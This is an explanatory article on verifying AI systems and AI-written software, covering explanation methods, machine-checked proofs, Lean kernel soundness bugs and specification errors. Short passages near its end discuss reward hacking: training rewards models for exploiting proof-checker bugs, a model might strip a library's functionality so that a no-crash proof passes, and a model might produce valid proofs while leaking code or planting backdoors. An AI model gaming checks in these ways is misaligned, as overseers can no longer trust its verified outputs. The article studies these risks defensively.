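Many engineers instead use feature-importance scores based on Shapley values, an idea from game theory, and estimate them with the popular tool SHAP. In the warning system, the light is on in 3 of the 16 possible combinations and in 3 of the 8 with the switch off, so learning that the switch is off raises the fraction with the light on from 3/16 to 3/8. The Shapley value averages such changes over every order in which one could learn the four features. The switch, the only irrelevant feature, gets the largest score, 0.17, while each detector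 gets −0.12.

The score's positive sign correctly reflects that the light is more likely to come on when the switch is off. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this as a defence of the score because the switch plays no part in keeping the light off, and nobody has to touch it to turn the light on. The score describes an average effect, so a list with the switch at the top would mislead someone who wants to know why the light is off now.

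Marques-Silva and Huang checked how often Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one, using all 65,534 classifiers that take four yes-no features and do not always give the same answer. Over every input to every classifier, this happened in about 10 per cent of cases. An irrelevant feature had the highest score of all in only 0.16 per cent. Real classifiers are not a random sample of these functions, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) acknowledges that such an exhaustive count is possible for only a few features. In practice, SHAP's estimates add further error. Marques-Silva and Huang report that the estimates showed little or no correlation with the exact Shapley values in their experiments.

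With a neural network, each solver query is a verification problem of the kind Reluplex solves, and a 28-by-28-pixel image requires 784 of them. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) saves time by first explaining a smaller, simplified network. Any set of features that forces the simplified network's decision also forces the original network's decision, though the set may be larger than necessary. The method then makes the network more detailed step by step and shortens the explanation. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) use straight-line bounds like those in α,β-CROWN to discard irrelevant features without testing them in a particular order. They describe their method as the first to scale to large networks while also making explanations smaller.

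An explanation that is computed quickly can still be hard to understand. A list of 60 pixels that force the label "seven" is exact, but a person learns very little from it. *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment* concedes that logical explanations in terms of pixels can be "useless in practice" and proposes asking about concepts such as shapes and colours instead. For example, a user might ask how far a network satisfies the statement that two people with the same credit risk get the same decision, whichever group they belong to. If the network falls short, the user can train it further with the statement as a constraint. But the network's version of a concept may satisfy the logic without matching what people mean by the word.

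### Recovering a program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried to recover the whole procedure that a network had learned. They used small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. One network learned to add binary numbers. Its hidden states formed four tight clusters, which is what one would expect if it was storing two bits. The researchers' program, MIPS, tried every way of labelling the clusters with two bits, tabulated how the bits changed at each step, and searched for the shortest formulas that fitted the table. It found these:

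```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here c and d are the next digits of the two numbers, and b is the carry. The first line makes the output digit 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. The second line carries a 1 if at least two of them are 1. This is the addition method children learn at school, applied to binary numbers. The researchers also used a verification tool to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length.

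MIPS recovered a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. All the networks had perfect test scores, so the 30 failures occurred during extraction. Some hidden states were too noisy to sort into clusters. Other networks, such as those that found the most common number in a list, used continuously varying quantities where MIPS needed whole numbers. Correct programs weren't always readable. For the sum of the last five numbers, MIPS first produced formulas full of constants such as 198 and 483. The program stored the last five numbers and added them up only after MIPS had simplified the network.

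In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small transformers into programs in RASP, a language whose operations match those of a transformer. Their method begins with an almost exact translation, which is far too long to read because it grows exponentially with the size of the network. It then removes every part that makes little difference to the output and replaces tables of learned numbers with simple operations such as "is the same as". They count the program as faithful if its predictions match the network's at every scored position on at least 90 per cent of inputs.

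The method often recovered short programs from networks that generalised to inputs longer than those they were trained on. One such program finds the most common symbol by counting how often each symbol occurs. The method failed on networks that did not generalise this way. Huang and colleagues suggest that those networks rely on more tangled mechanisms, in which case there may be no short program to find. That would seriously limit the method, because people most need explanations of networks that generalise badly.

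### Whether the rules help people

A faithful explanation may still not help anyone. The obvious test is to show the rules to one group of people, withhold them from another, and compare how well the groups predict the model's decisions or spot its mistakes. Stan and colleagues find that few studies in this field involve human participants. Most papers instead measure fidelity and size, but a reader could learn nothing from a tree with 7,967 nodes even if its fidelity were perfect.

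The few studies cited suggest that presentation affects how easily people understand an explanation. Booth and colleagues (2019) examined how people cope with different ways of writing the same logic. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) showed that imitation models can be easier to understand when they use concepts from the subject area instead of raw features. Neither study establishes that rules help people correct a model.

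### Language models and written reasoning

No one has turned a whole large language model into readable rules, but researchers have replaced some parts with them. An attention head is a component that determines which other words the model draws on as it processes each word. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) recorded the attention patterns of heads in several models as the models processed simple stories. They gave these patterns to another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, which wrote short Python programs to predict them from the text alone.

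The researchers scored each program by how much its attention pattern overlapped with the real one. If a head puts 80 per cent of its attention on the previous word and 20 per cent on the first word, while the program puts all of it on the previous word, the overlap is 0.8 and the two patterns together cover 1.2. Dividing 0.8 by 1.2 gives a score of 67 per cent. The best programs averaged 69 per cent for GPT-2 and 79 per cent for Llama-3B, a model with about three billion parameters. For nearly all of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one Claude had written for a different head.

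Hayes and colleagues then replaced the models' real attention patterns with the programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads made the models only moderately worse at predicting text, with perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rising by as little as 16 per cent on average. Programs of the wrong type raised perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent after replacing at most a tenth of the heads, so the right ones evidently capture something real about the heads' attention. But the researchers replaced the best-matched heads first, and many of these do little. On question-answering tests, GPT-2 did about as well with heads deleted as with heads replaced, until roughly half were gone. The programs also describe only where a head looks, and don't explain what it does with the information or how the rest of the network works.

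Other researchers look for circuits, the groups of components responsible for a particular behaviour. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes that newer methods extend this search to larger models, and asks whether a language model could read another network's weights directly, as if they were a program. Huang and colleagues point out that a circuit usually applies only to inputs of a certain length and form, so it explains less than a program would.

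The reasoning that many language models write before they answer looks much more like MYCIN's trace. It is also part of the computation, because each word the model writes becomes input for the next. But MYCIN could draw a conclusion only by applying a rule, and the rule appeared in the trace because MYCIN had applied it. A language model's answer need not come from its written steps. The model may compute the answer before it writes the steps, or it may write steps that support one answer and then give another.

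One way to test a step in a model's written reasoning is to change it. If the reasoning says that a patient is allergic to penicillin, a researcher can alter that sentence and let the model continue. If the recommendation stays the same, the sentence did not determine it. Stan and colleagues warn that explanations in ordinary language may sound plausible without reflecting what happened inside the model, and they list verifying such explanations as an open problem.

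When a language model passes a problem to a solver, the solver's part of the work leaves a more reliable trace, because the solver can identify the rules that produced its result. Amazon's solver did this when two clauses of Ryanair's refund policy conflicted. But nothing records how the model translated the problem into logic before the solver ran.

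## Machine-checked proofs for software written by AI

A program that comes with a proof can be checked even if nobody understands how its author works, just as a finished exam timetable can. A language model writes both the code and the proof, and a small, separate program checks the proof. If any step fails, for example because the model made it up, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers this one of the best uses of language models.

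### From a specification to a running program

Suppose a library hands out the contents of a buffer, a block of memory, in chunks. The buffer holds `cap` bytes, the caller has already read `pos` of them, and now requests `len` more. If the library copies too many bytes, it reads memory beyond the end of the buffer, which may crash the program or leak a password. In the proof assistant Lean, the calculation and its proof take five lines:

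```
def chunk (cap pos len : Nat) : Nat := min len (cap - pos)

theorem in_bounds (cap pos len : Nat) (h : pos ≤ cap) :
    pos + chunk cap pos len ≤ cap := by
  unfold chunk
  omega
```

The first line is the code. It returns the number of bytes requested or the number left, whichever is smaller. With a 64-byte buffer, 40 bytes already read and 40 requested, it returns 24. The next two lines, up to `:=`, are the specification. They require the copied bytes to end within the buffer whenever `pos` is no greater than `cap`. A person has to write or at least approve the specification, because a useless function that always returns 0 would also satisfy it.

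The rest is the proof, in which `unfold` replaces the function's name with its definition and `omega`, a procedure built into Lean, works out the remaining arithmetic. For longer proofs, the model searches by trying a step, reading the error message and trying another. If the model had written `min len cap`, an easy mistake, it would have to correct the code before it could find a proof, because 40 + min(40, 64) is 80, which is more than 64.

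A program that reads many chunks also needs a loop invariant, a condition that holds before the first read and that every read preserves. Here the invariant is that `pos` never exceeds `cap`. It holds at the start, when `pos` is 0, and the theorem shows that it still holds after each read. Invariants for real software can be much harder to find. *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), from the makers of Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, points out that writing them takes a knowledge of logic that most developers don't have.

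Lean turns the finished proof into elementary steps, and its kernel, a comparatively small core program, checks them against fixed rules of logic. A bug in `omega` therefore can't make Lean accept a false theorem as long as the kernel works. Someone also has to check that the theorem is the approved one, because the model could have proved an easier version that applies only when `pos` is 0. The model could also add an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, and an axiom such as "0 = 1" would let it prove anything.

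Finally, a compiler turns the function into machine code and can introduce its own errors. Even simple arithmetic needs care, because 3 − 5 is 0 for Lean's whole numbers but 18,446,744,073,709,551,614 for unsigned 64-bit numbers in C. To guard against errors at this step, engineers can prove the compiler correct or prove their theorem directly about the machine code.

### What proofs cost before language models

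The operating-system kernel seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof took 20 person-years and is 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines of proof for every line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) notes that building the kernel had taken only about two person-years. The machine-checked proofs for CompCert, a C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler.

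The US defence research agency DARPA tested software with such proofs on real vehicles. Starting in 2012, its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) put seL4 and other verified components into a small quadcopter and into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Professional attackers were given full control of a part of the helicopter's mission computer that ran ordinary Linux. They could crash that part but could not break out of it to interfere with the flight. Linux was not verified, so the result depended on seL4 isolating the compromised part from the rest of the system.

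At first, language models only helped experts. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that Claude Code completed many complicated proof steps but needed an expert as its "project manager". In a later project, AI agents proved memory safety for parts of liblzma, a compression library. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,595 agent sessions on one decoding function. People controlled the specifications while the agents wrote the proofs. The work also exposed a case where the library's behaviour is undefined under the rules of C.

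### 239 entry points in 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs on a much larger scale, without anyone having to write a specification by hand. They started from fuzzing, which tests a library by running it on huge numbers of random inputs and checking for crashes. Libraries in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, already come with harnesses, short programs that pass each input to the library. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the method as turning tests into proofs.

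A compiler combines a library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, an open processor design. It inserts checks that turn an invalid memory access into an immediate crash, since the program might otherwise continue with corrupted data. Another tool adds mathematical models of the processor and of Linux and generates a theorem that, roughly, this program never crashes. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, the tool generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

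Each theorem covers one entry point, meaning one harness and the library code it uses. It guarantees that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could never try them all. The guarantee holds however the modelled Linux responds and wherever it places the program's data in memory, but the model allows only a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. Some harnesses also contain assertions about results, for example that compressing a file and decompressing it returns the original, which the proofs also cover.

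The Russian technology site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proofs total about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction.

Claude found and patched hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some of which had gone undetected for years. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Other bugs appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to try because long inputs are slow to run. A proof has to cover long inputs as well as short ones. But when Claude changed a library, the theorem applies to the changed version, so users of the original are no safer until its maintainers adopt the patch.

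The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). That is far less than seL4's 20 person-years, but seL4's proof covers what the kernel does, while most of these theorems show only that a program doesn't crash. Claude's computing bill is also still an obstacle, and Lim and colleagues list the number of tokens used per proof among the things that must fall before verification can become routine. Claude also failed to prove some specifications. Anthropic is publishing these, along with proofs for programs that needed no changes, and has invited outsiders to check the work.

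Two smaller projects in the same study proved more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows the published standard for its data format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language. The proof does not show that the description matches the real Python, which has to be tested. The new interpreter and the standard one gave the same result on 99.95 per cent of more than 1.7 million random programs, and the differences were known edge cases.

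### One read or many

A harness usually makes a fixed series of calls to a library, and the theorem covers only that series. Lim and colleagues show how this can leave out a bug, using an invented library that mistakenly limits each read to `min len cap` bytes. Its harness opens a buffer, reads up to 64 bytes once and closes it. Because `pos` is 0 at that read, the library copies at most `cap` bytes and stays within the buffer. Claude could prove this for every input despite the bug, which appears when a program reads a 64-byte buffer in two chunks of 40 and the second read runs 16 bytes past the end.

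Lim and colleagues propose replacing these harnesses with ones that cover every legitimate use of a library. Such a harness treats its input as a list of any length, containing instructions to open, read or close in any order. It skips calls that misuse the library, such as a read after the buffer is closed. AI agents worked out the rules for legitimate use from each library's code and documentation, and wrote the rules about call order in temporal logic. The researchers then reviewed the harnesses. They did this for 29 of the 32 libraries with published proofs. The table shows the share of each library's public functions that appear in the harness.

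| Library | Purpose | Fuzzing harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | Compression | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| zstd | Compression | 30.3% | 90.4% |
| libpcap | Recording network traffic | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| cJSON | Reading and writing JSON data | 6.5% | 100% |
| Average of all 29 | | 22.1% | 89.3% |

The low numbers for the fuzzing harnesses probably exaggerate the gap, because a harness that calls a single function by name may still run much of the library's internal code. But the objection about repeated calls doesn't depend on these numbers. The researchers found new bugs when they used the new harnesses for ordinary testing.

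The researchers have not proved any theorems about the new harnesses and offer them as a challenge to others. A prover can follow a fixed series of calls from start to finish, but when a harness allows any number of calls in any order, the prover needs an invariant for everything the library keeps in memory between calls, and must prove it at the level of machine code. They also left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two libraries that encrypt internet traffic, because each has more than 2,000 public functions and a harness for that many would be too large to review properly.

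Google researchers have proved more demanding properties of one important piece of software, the reference code of the messaging app Signal. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) had one AI agent write specifications with human guidance while other agents searched for proofs. One of the properties is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. The proofs apply to the machine code of the unmodified software. They run to about 6.5 million lines of Lean but rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, which experts could realistically review, though it would take a long time.

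### What users still have to trust

Users of Anthropic and Theorem's results don't have to read the proofs, but they have to trust the harness, the theorem, the models of RISC-V and Linux, Rocq's kernel, and the computer that runs it. They don't have to trust the compiler, because the theorem is about the compiled program.

This list is much longer when the proof applies to source code. *From Rocq to Metal* (2026) presents an app that signs transactions on a hardware wallet, a small device for storing cryptocurrency keys. The app's logic has a proof in Rocq, but several translation programs, including two compilers, stand between that logic and the device. The trusted base includes all of these programs and the device code that implements the proof's axioms. A verified compiler such as CompCert removes part of the problem, because its proof guarantees that the output behaves like the source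 program if the source has no undefined behaviour. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) explains that errors could still come from CompCert's formal descriptions of C and of the target machine, or from the way it calls outside algorithms.

A proof about machine code needs an accurate model of the processor. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents helped verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel, using a published model of RISC-V. The researchers tested the model against the expected behaviour of the instructions, but the tests don't cover every case. The model is also too specific in places. It fixes the size and layout of the cache that stores recent address translations, so the proof may not apply to a chip with a different cache. The proof also relies on the correctness of a short Python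 script that copies the kernel's bytes into Rocq. Rocq's command for listing the axioms behind a theorem found three for xv6. One is the standard principle that two functions are equal if they give equal results for every input, and the processor model needs the other two.

Most laptops and servers don't use RISC-V, and a theorem about a RISC-V program doesn't directly cover the same library compiled for another processor. The security firm Zellic is therefore working on x86, a much more common instruction set. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes the first results and says that x86 is notably harder to model. The models that Anthropic and Theorem used still don't cover multithreaded programs or hardware faults.

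Bugs do turn up in the unverified parts. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib that AI agents had produced in Lean, and finding a buffer overflow. The bug was in Lean's runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program needs, which the proof did not cover.

### False theorems in Lean

In July 2026, Lean's kernel turned out to accept false proofs. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, written with AI assistance, that supposedly disproved the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The file contained no "sorry", the word that marks an unfinished step in Lean, and Lean accepted it.

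On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of "False", a statement that no sound system can prove. Anyone who can prove "False" can prove every other statement, including that `min len cap` never reads past the end of a buffer. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after his report and released it the same day, according to their own account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

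The fault involved nested data types, such as a tree that stores its branches as a list of smaller trees. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the kernel's incomplete handling of some of these types bypassed the type checker, which is supposed to reject malformed proofs. Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from possibly dishonest authors, did not prevent the attack.

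One safeguard is to run each proof through a second, independently written checker. One such checker, nanoda, did not have this bug but had a different one, and Kumar built a proof that exploited both bugs, so Lean and nanoda both accepted it. Independent programmers can also make the same mistake. When Lean's developers fixed another kernel bug, they found that nanoda had accepted the same false proof as Lean. They believe a third checker, lean4lean, does not have that bug.

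Patrick Hulin had found another bug in the kernel with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July. It was less serious because an attacker could use it only by running a hostile program in the same process as the kernel, where the program already had simpler ways to get a false proof accepted. Proof files in Lean can contain programs, so anyone who receives a proof from an untrusted model should check it in a separate process. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a nonsensical proof that Lean also marked as correct. The proof exploited a function that extracts parts of a text, not a fault in the kernel.

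Kleppmann had written that it was "virtually impossible" to get an invalid proof past a checker. That is probably still true of honest mistakes, which would hardly ever trigger such obscure bugs. But some kinds of training reward a model for accepted proofs, and so also reward it for finding these bugs. Repairs at least take little work, because users can run the corrected checker on all their old proofs without repeating the search. Anthropic and Theorem's proofs use Rocq, whose kernel is separate from Lean's, but the Signal proofs rely on Lean's kernel.

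### Verified code from an unsafe model

A proof about a program gives no assurance about the model that wrote it. Suppose a model writes the `chunk` function and a correct proof, and in the same session emails the company's source code to a stranger. The kernel will still accept the proof, and the function will be as reliable as if an honest engineer had written it. The next program the model writes, perhaps without a proof, may contain a deliberate backdoor. A programme at the British research agency ARIA aims to extend such guarantees to everything an AI system does, which would require a model of the world and a specification that covers more than one function.

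Verified code can also do harm. For example, a proof that a program never crashes on any input does not rule out that the program copies a user's private files to an attacker.

Anthropic and Theorem had to guard against a milder version of this problem in their own study. Claude was free to edit the code, and the easiest way to keep a library from crashing is to remove most of what it does. So they penalised every patch and gave Claude extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected. They also logged and audited all the patches, because Rocq's kernel would have accepted a proof about a library that no longer did anything useful.

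## Errors in turning intentions into formal rules

Machine-checked proofs, shields, tool-call monitors, plan validators and rule bases can compare a system's behaviour only with a formal rule, not with the intention behind it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* acknowledges this weakness. Lean can show that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one the user meant.

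### Four kinds of error

Suppose a company wants a monitor for its payment agent and gives an engineer this instruction: "A manager must approve every large payment before it goes out." The formal rule the engineer writes can be wrong in four ways.

| Error | Formal rule | What the monitor allows |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslated rule | Every large payment gets a manager's approval at some time | A payment on Monday with approval on Friday |
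| Missing rule | As intended, but no rule forbids splitting a payment | Ten payments of 5,000 euros instead of one of 50,000 |
| Vague word with an arbitrary meaning | "Large" means over 10,000 euros | A payment of 9,000 euros that the directors would have called large |
| Rule satisfied trivially | The rule covers payments labelled "large", but no program ever adds the label | Every payment |

A careful reader can find a mistranslation by comparing the formula with the original sentence. That doesn't help with a missing rule, such as one for split payments, because it is also missing from the sentence. A vague word has no correct translation until the company decides what it means. A trivially satisfied rule is easy to mistake for success because the monitor never reports a violation.

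Mathematics has the same problems, although its language is more precise. *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026) lists six formal objects that the integral sign on a blackboard could stand for. A lecture at VIASM (2026), a mathematics institute in Hanoi, gives a trivial formal version of "every prime greater than 2 is odd". This version assumes that p is prime and equals 4, and concludes that p is odd. No prime equals 4, so the claim can be proved without checking any case.

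### What a Lean theorem states

In the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains how to judge claims about machine-checked theorems. One of his examples is a two-line Lean definition that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3, then a<sup>n</sup> + b<sup>n</sup> never equals c<sup>n</sup>. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But the real theorem is about positive numbers, whereas Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

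This mistake is fairly harmless, because any attempt to prove the statement would fail and somebody would look for the reason. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. If the code covered only n = 3, for example, the statement would be true and much easier to prove, and Lean would accept the proof without warning.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with such code. In around 38 of these cases, or roughly one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, so Lean has not checked it. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. The code does prove what it states, and OpenAI never claimed that it always stated the main result.

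Buzzard proposes four questions for any Lean code, and particularly for code that an AI has written:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Answering the first question can require reading far more than two lines, because a statement depends on the definitions behind it. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture relies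 on over 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard library and has no proof to provide such evidence.

Compiling a large proof can also be hard. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory trying to compile it. He succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory.

For the third question, a person can write the intended statement in one file and have Lean's Comparator tool check that the AI's file proves exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. For the fourth, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean now includes four additional kernels and a command that runs a proof through all of them. This makes a false proof like those of July 2026 much less likely to go unnoticed.

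Artificial Wasteland is a website whose pages are written by instances of an AI model. Its *The Footprint Moved* applies the four questions to 26 Lean files behind those pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems in other files relied on an axiom that their pages said they avoided. AI agents tried to answer the first question by comparing the pages with the code, and this turned up the largest group of errors. Thirteen sentences on the pages claimed more than the files proved, and the agents listed another twenty possible mismatches. In most of these, a file proved something about its own definition, while the page described the real thing that the definition stood for.

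Even when a theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the proof Lean checks may differ from the one people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result even though the original proof was wrong.

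Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves a weaker result. Another estimate has different terms and a different derivation in the two versions. The theorem is still proved in Lean, and they do not say that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the Lean check doesn't cover the paper's intermediate steps, which mathematicians may want to reuse.

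### How accurately language models translate

Language models are now the most common way to translate ordinary sentences into temporal logic, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). To translate "do not visit the charger until you have visited the red shelf", a program must first find the sentence's structure, (¬A) U B, where U means "until". It must then connect A and B to the right objects on the robot's map, which researchers call grounding.

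Older tests measured only the structure, and *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English and Walker, 2025) found that near-perfect scores on these tests hid poor grounding. *GinSign* (2025) reports scores for both. Two specialised systems got the structure right in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. One of them, Lang2LTL, also attempts grounding, and when the objects had to be right too, its accuracy fell to 73.6 per cent for traffic lights, 59.0 per cent for search and rescue, and 38.8 per cent for a warehouse. A system that only prompted GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, got about 42 per cent of the structures right. Newer models do better but still make many errors, as the tests with household safety rules showed.

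The most informative test for program specifications is *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026), which contains 581 tasks from the programming competition site Codeforces. In each task, a model reads a problem in English and writes two formal conditions, one for valid inputs and one for correct outputs. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the possible mistakes with a program that receives a sorted list and a number and returns the number's first position, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent.

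| Mistake in the specification | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|
| It requires every number to be larger than the one before | It rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| It does not require a sorted list | It accepts the invalid list 3, 2, 3 |
| It does not allow the answer −1 | It rejects −1 when 24 is not in the list |
| It allows any position of the number | It accepts position 3 for the number 20, which first appears at position 1 |

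A specification that accepts wrong answers is worse than one that is too strict, because a faulty program can pass with a valid proof. When a specification is too strict, a correct program fails verification and someone investigates.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote acceptable specifications for 77.8 per cent of the tasks, other frontier models for 51.1 to 57.8 per cent, and open models for 21.5 to 25.5 per cent. The models often failed to specify problems for which they could write correct code. These figures may be too high, since the scores kept falling as Agarwal and colleagues added more tests and made them more varied. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), no model specified every program correctly, and extra tests again exposed wrong specifications that would otherwise have passed. Expert reviewers can also miss subtle errors, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*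 (2026) points out.

### Bugs in formally verified systems

People made such errors in verified software long before language models wrote any of it. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) found 16 bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and each came with machine-checked proofs.

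| Part of the system | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Specification | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Unverified code that connects the servers to networks and disks | 11 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and looked specifically for bugs in the protocols, the complicated procedures that keep the servers consistent. They found none, although mature unverified systems have many such bugs, so the proofs evidently worked for the parts they covered. The faults were in the assumptions around those parts, typically in only a few hundred lines of code.

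Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages, so an old update could arrive again and overwrite a newer one. Verdi's connecting code assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece, and a server crashed when one was split. In IronFleet, if the underlying solver crashed, a script misread the verifier's output and reported any program as verified, even one that asserted "false".

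One of the two specification errors was in a photo-sharing example for Chapar. A test was supposed to confirm that anyone who could see a post could also see its photo, but it checked for the post again instead. The program had just established that the post was there, so the test could never fail.

The other error was in IronFleet. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, so the server has to recognise the repeat, or a request to add 1 might add 2. IronFleet did recognise repeats, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, and the program still passed verification. They considered this a missing rule, but IronFleet's developers disagreed because their understanding of "linearizability", the property they had set out to prove, didn't include carrying out each request exactly once. Experts in the same field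 had given the term two meanings, and the proof could not show which one users expected.

A specification may also describe a simpler system than the one people run. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) describes an example in ZooKeeper, a widely used coordination service. ZooKeeper's specification treats one action as a single step, but the real program splits it into several concurrent operations for speed. Checking the specification therefore can't reveal bugs that depend on the order of these operations. The researchers found that such gaps between specification and code are common in other projects.

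### Ways to find a wrong rule

One remedy is to translate the formal rule back into plain language. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) automates this with a language model. The model formalises a sentence, translates the formula back into English and formalises that translation. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, the system looks for the step that went wrong and tries to repair it. The researchers tested the method on 150 traffic rules with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

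Agreement between the formulas is only partial evidence that the translation is correct. Suppose the sentence is "stop if a train is approaching or the lights are flashing", and the first translation leaves out the lights. An accurate back-translation and the second formula will leave them out too, so the solver finds no difference. Someone still has to compare the back-translation with the original sentence. Bastounis and colleagues also object that the back-translation may itself be unfaithful.

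Engineers can also have several models translate the same sentence independently and accept the result only if the translations agree. In Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, this reduced wrong approvals but also roughly halved the correct ones. This method can't catch a misunderstanding that all the models share.

Asking another AI to judge the translation takes less work but has a poor record. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, a language-model judge missed 26 per cent of the faulty specifications that tests caught. Bastounis and colleagues describe a larger failure from spring 2026, when Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta's paper reported that 56 per cent of the target statements in one book had been formalised, but a Lean user who examined the formalised statements could not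 find one without a fatal error.

The strongest evidence supports using tests that a good specification must reject. Agarwal and colleagues took many of their tests from "hacks", inputs that Codeforces competitors designed to break each other's programs. These exposed errors that the official tests missed. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) similarly uses incorrect programs. Its benchmark of 1,403 programs has up to one correct and two incorrect solutions per problem.

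Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that generates bad programs by disabling random parts of a verified program, then runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may not cover the disabled part. The tool rediscovered IronFleet's missing rule, taking an average of 18 attempts on one function and 8,015 on another. This method only finds gaps in the specification of things the program already does. It would not have found the missing rule against split payments, because the payment agent has no code to prevent them.

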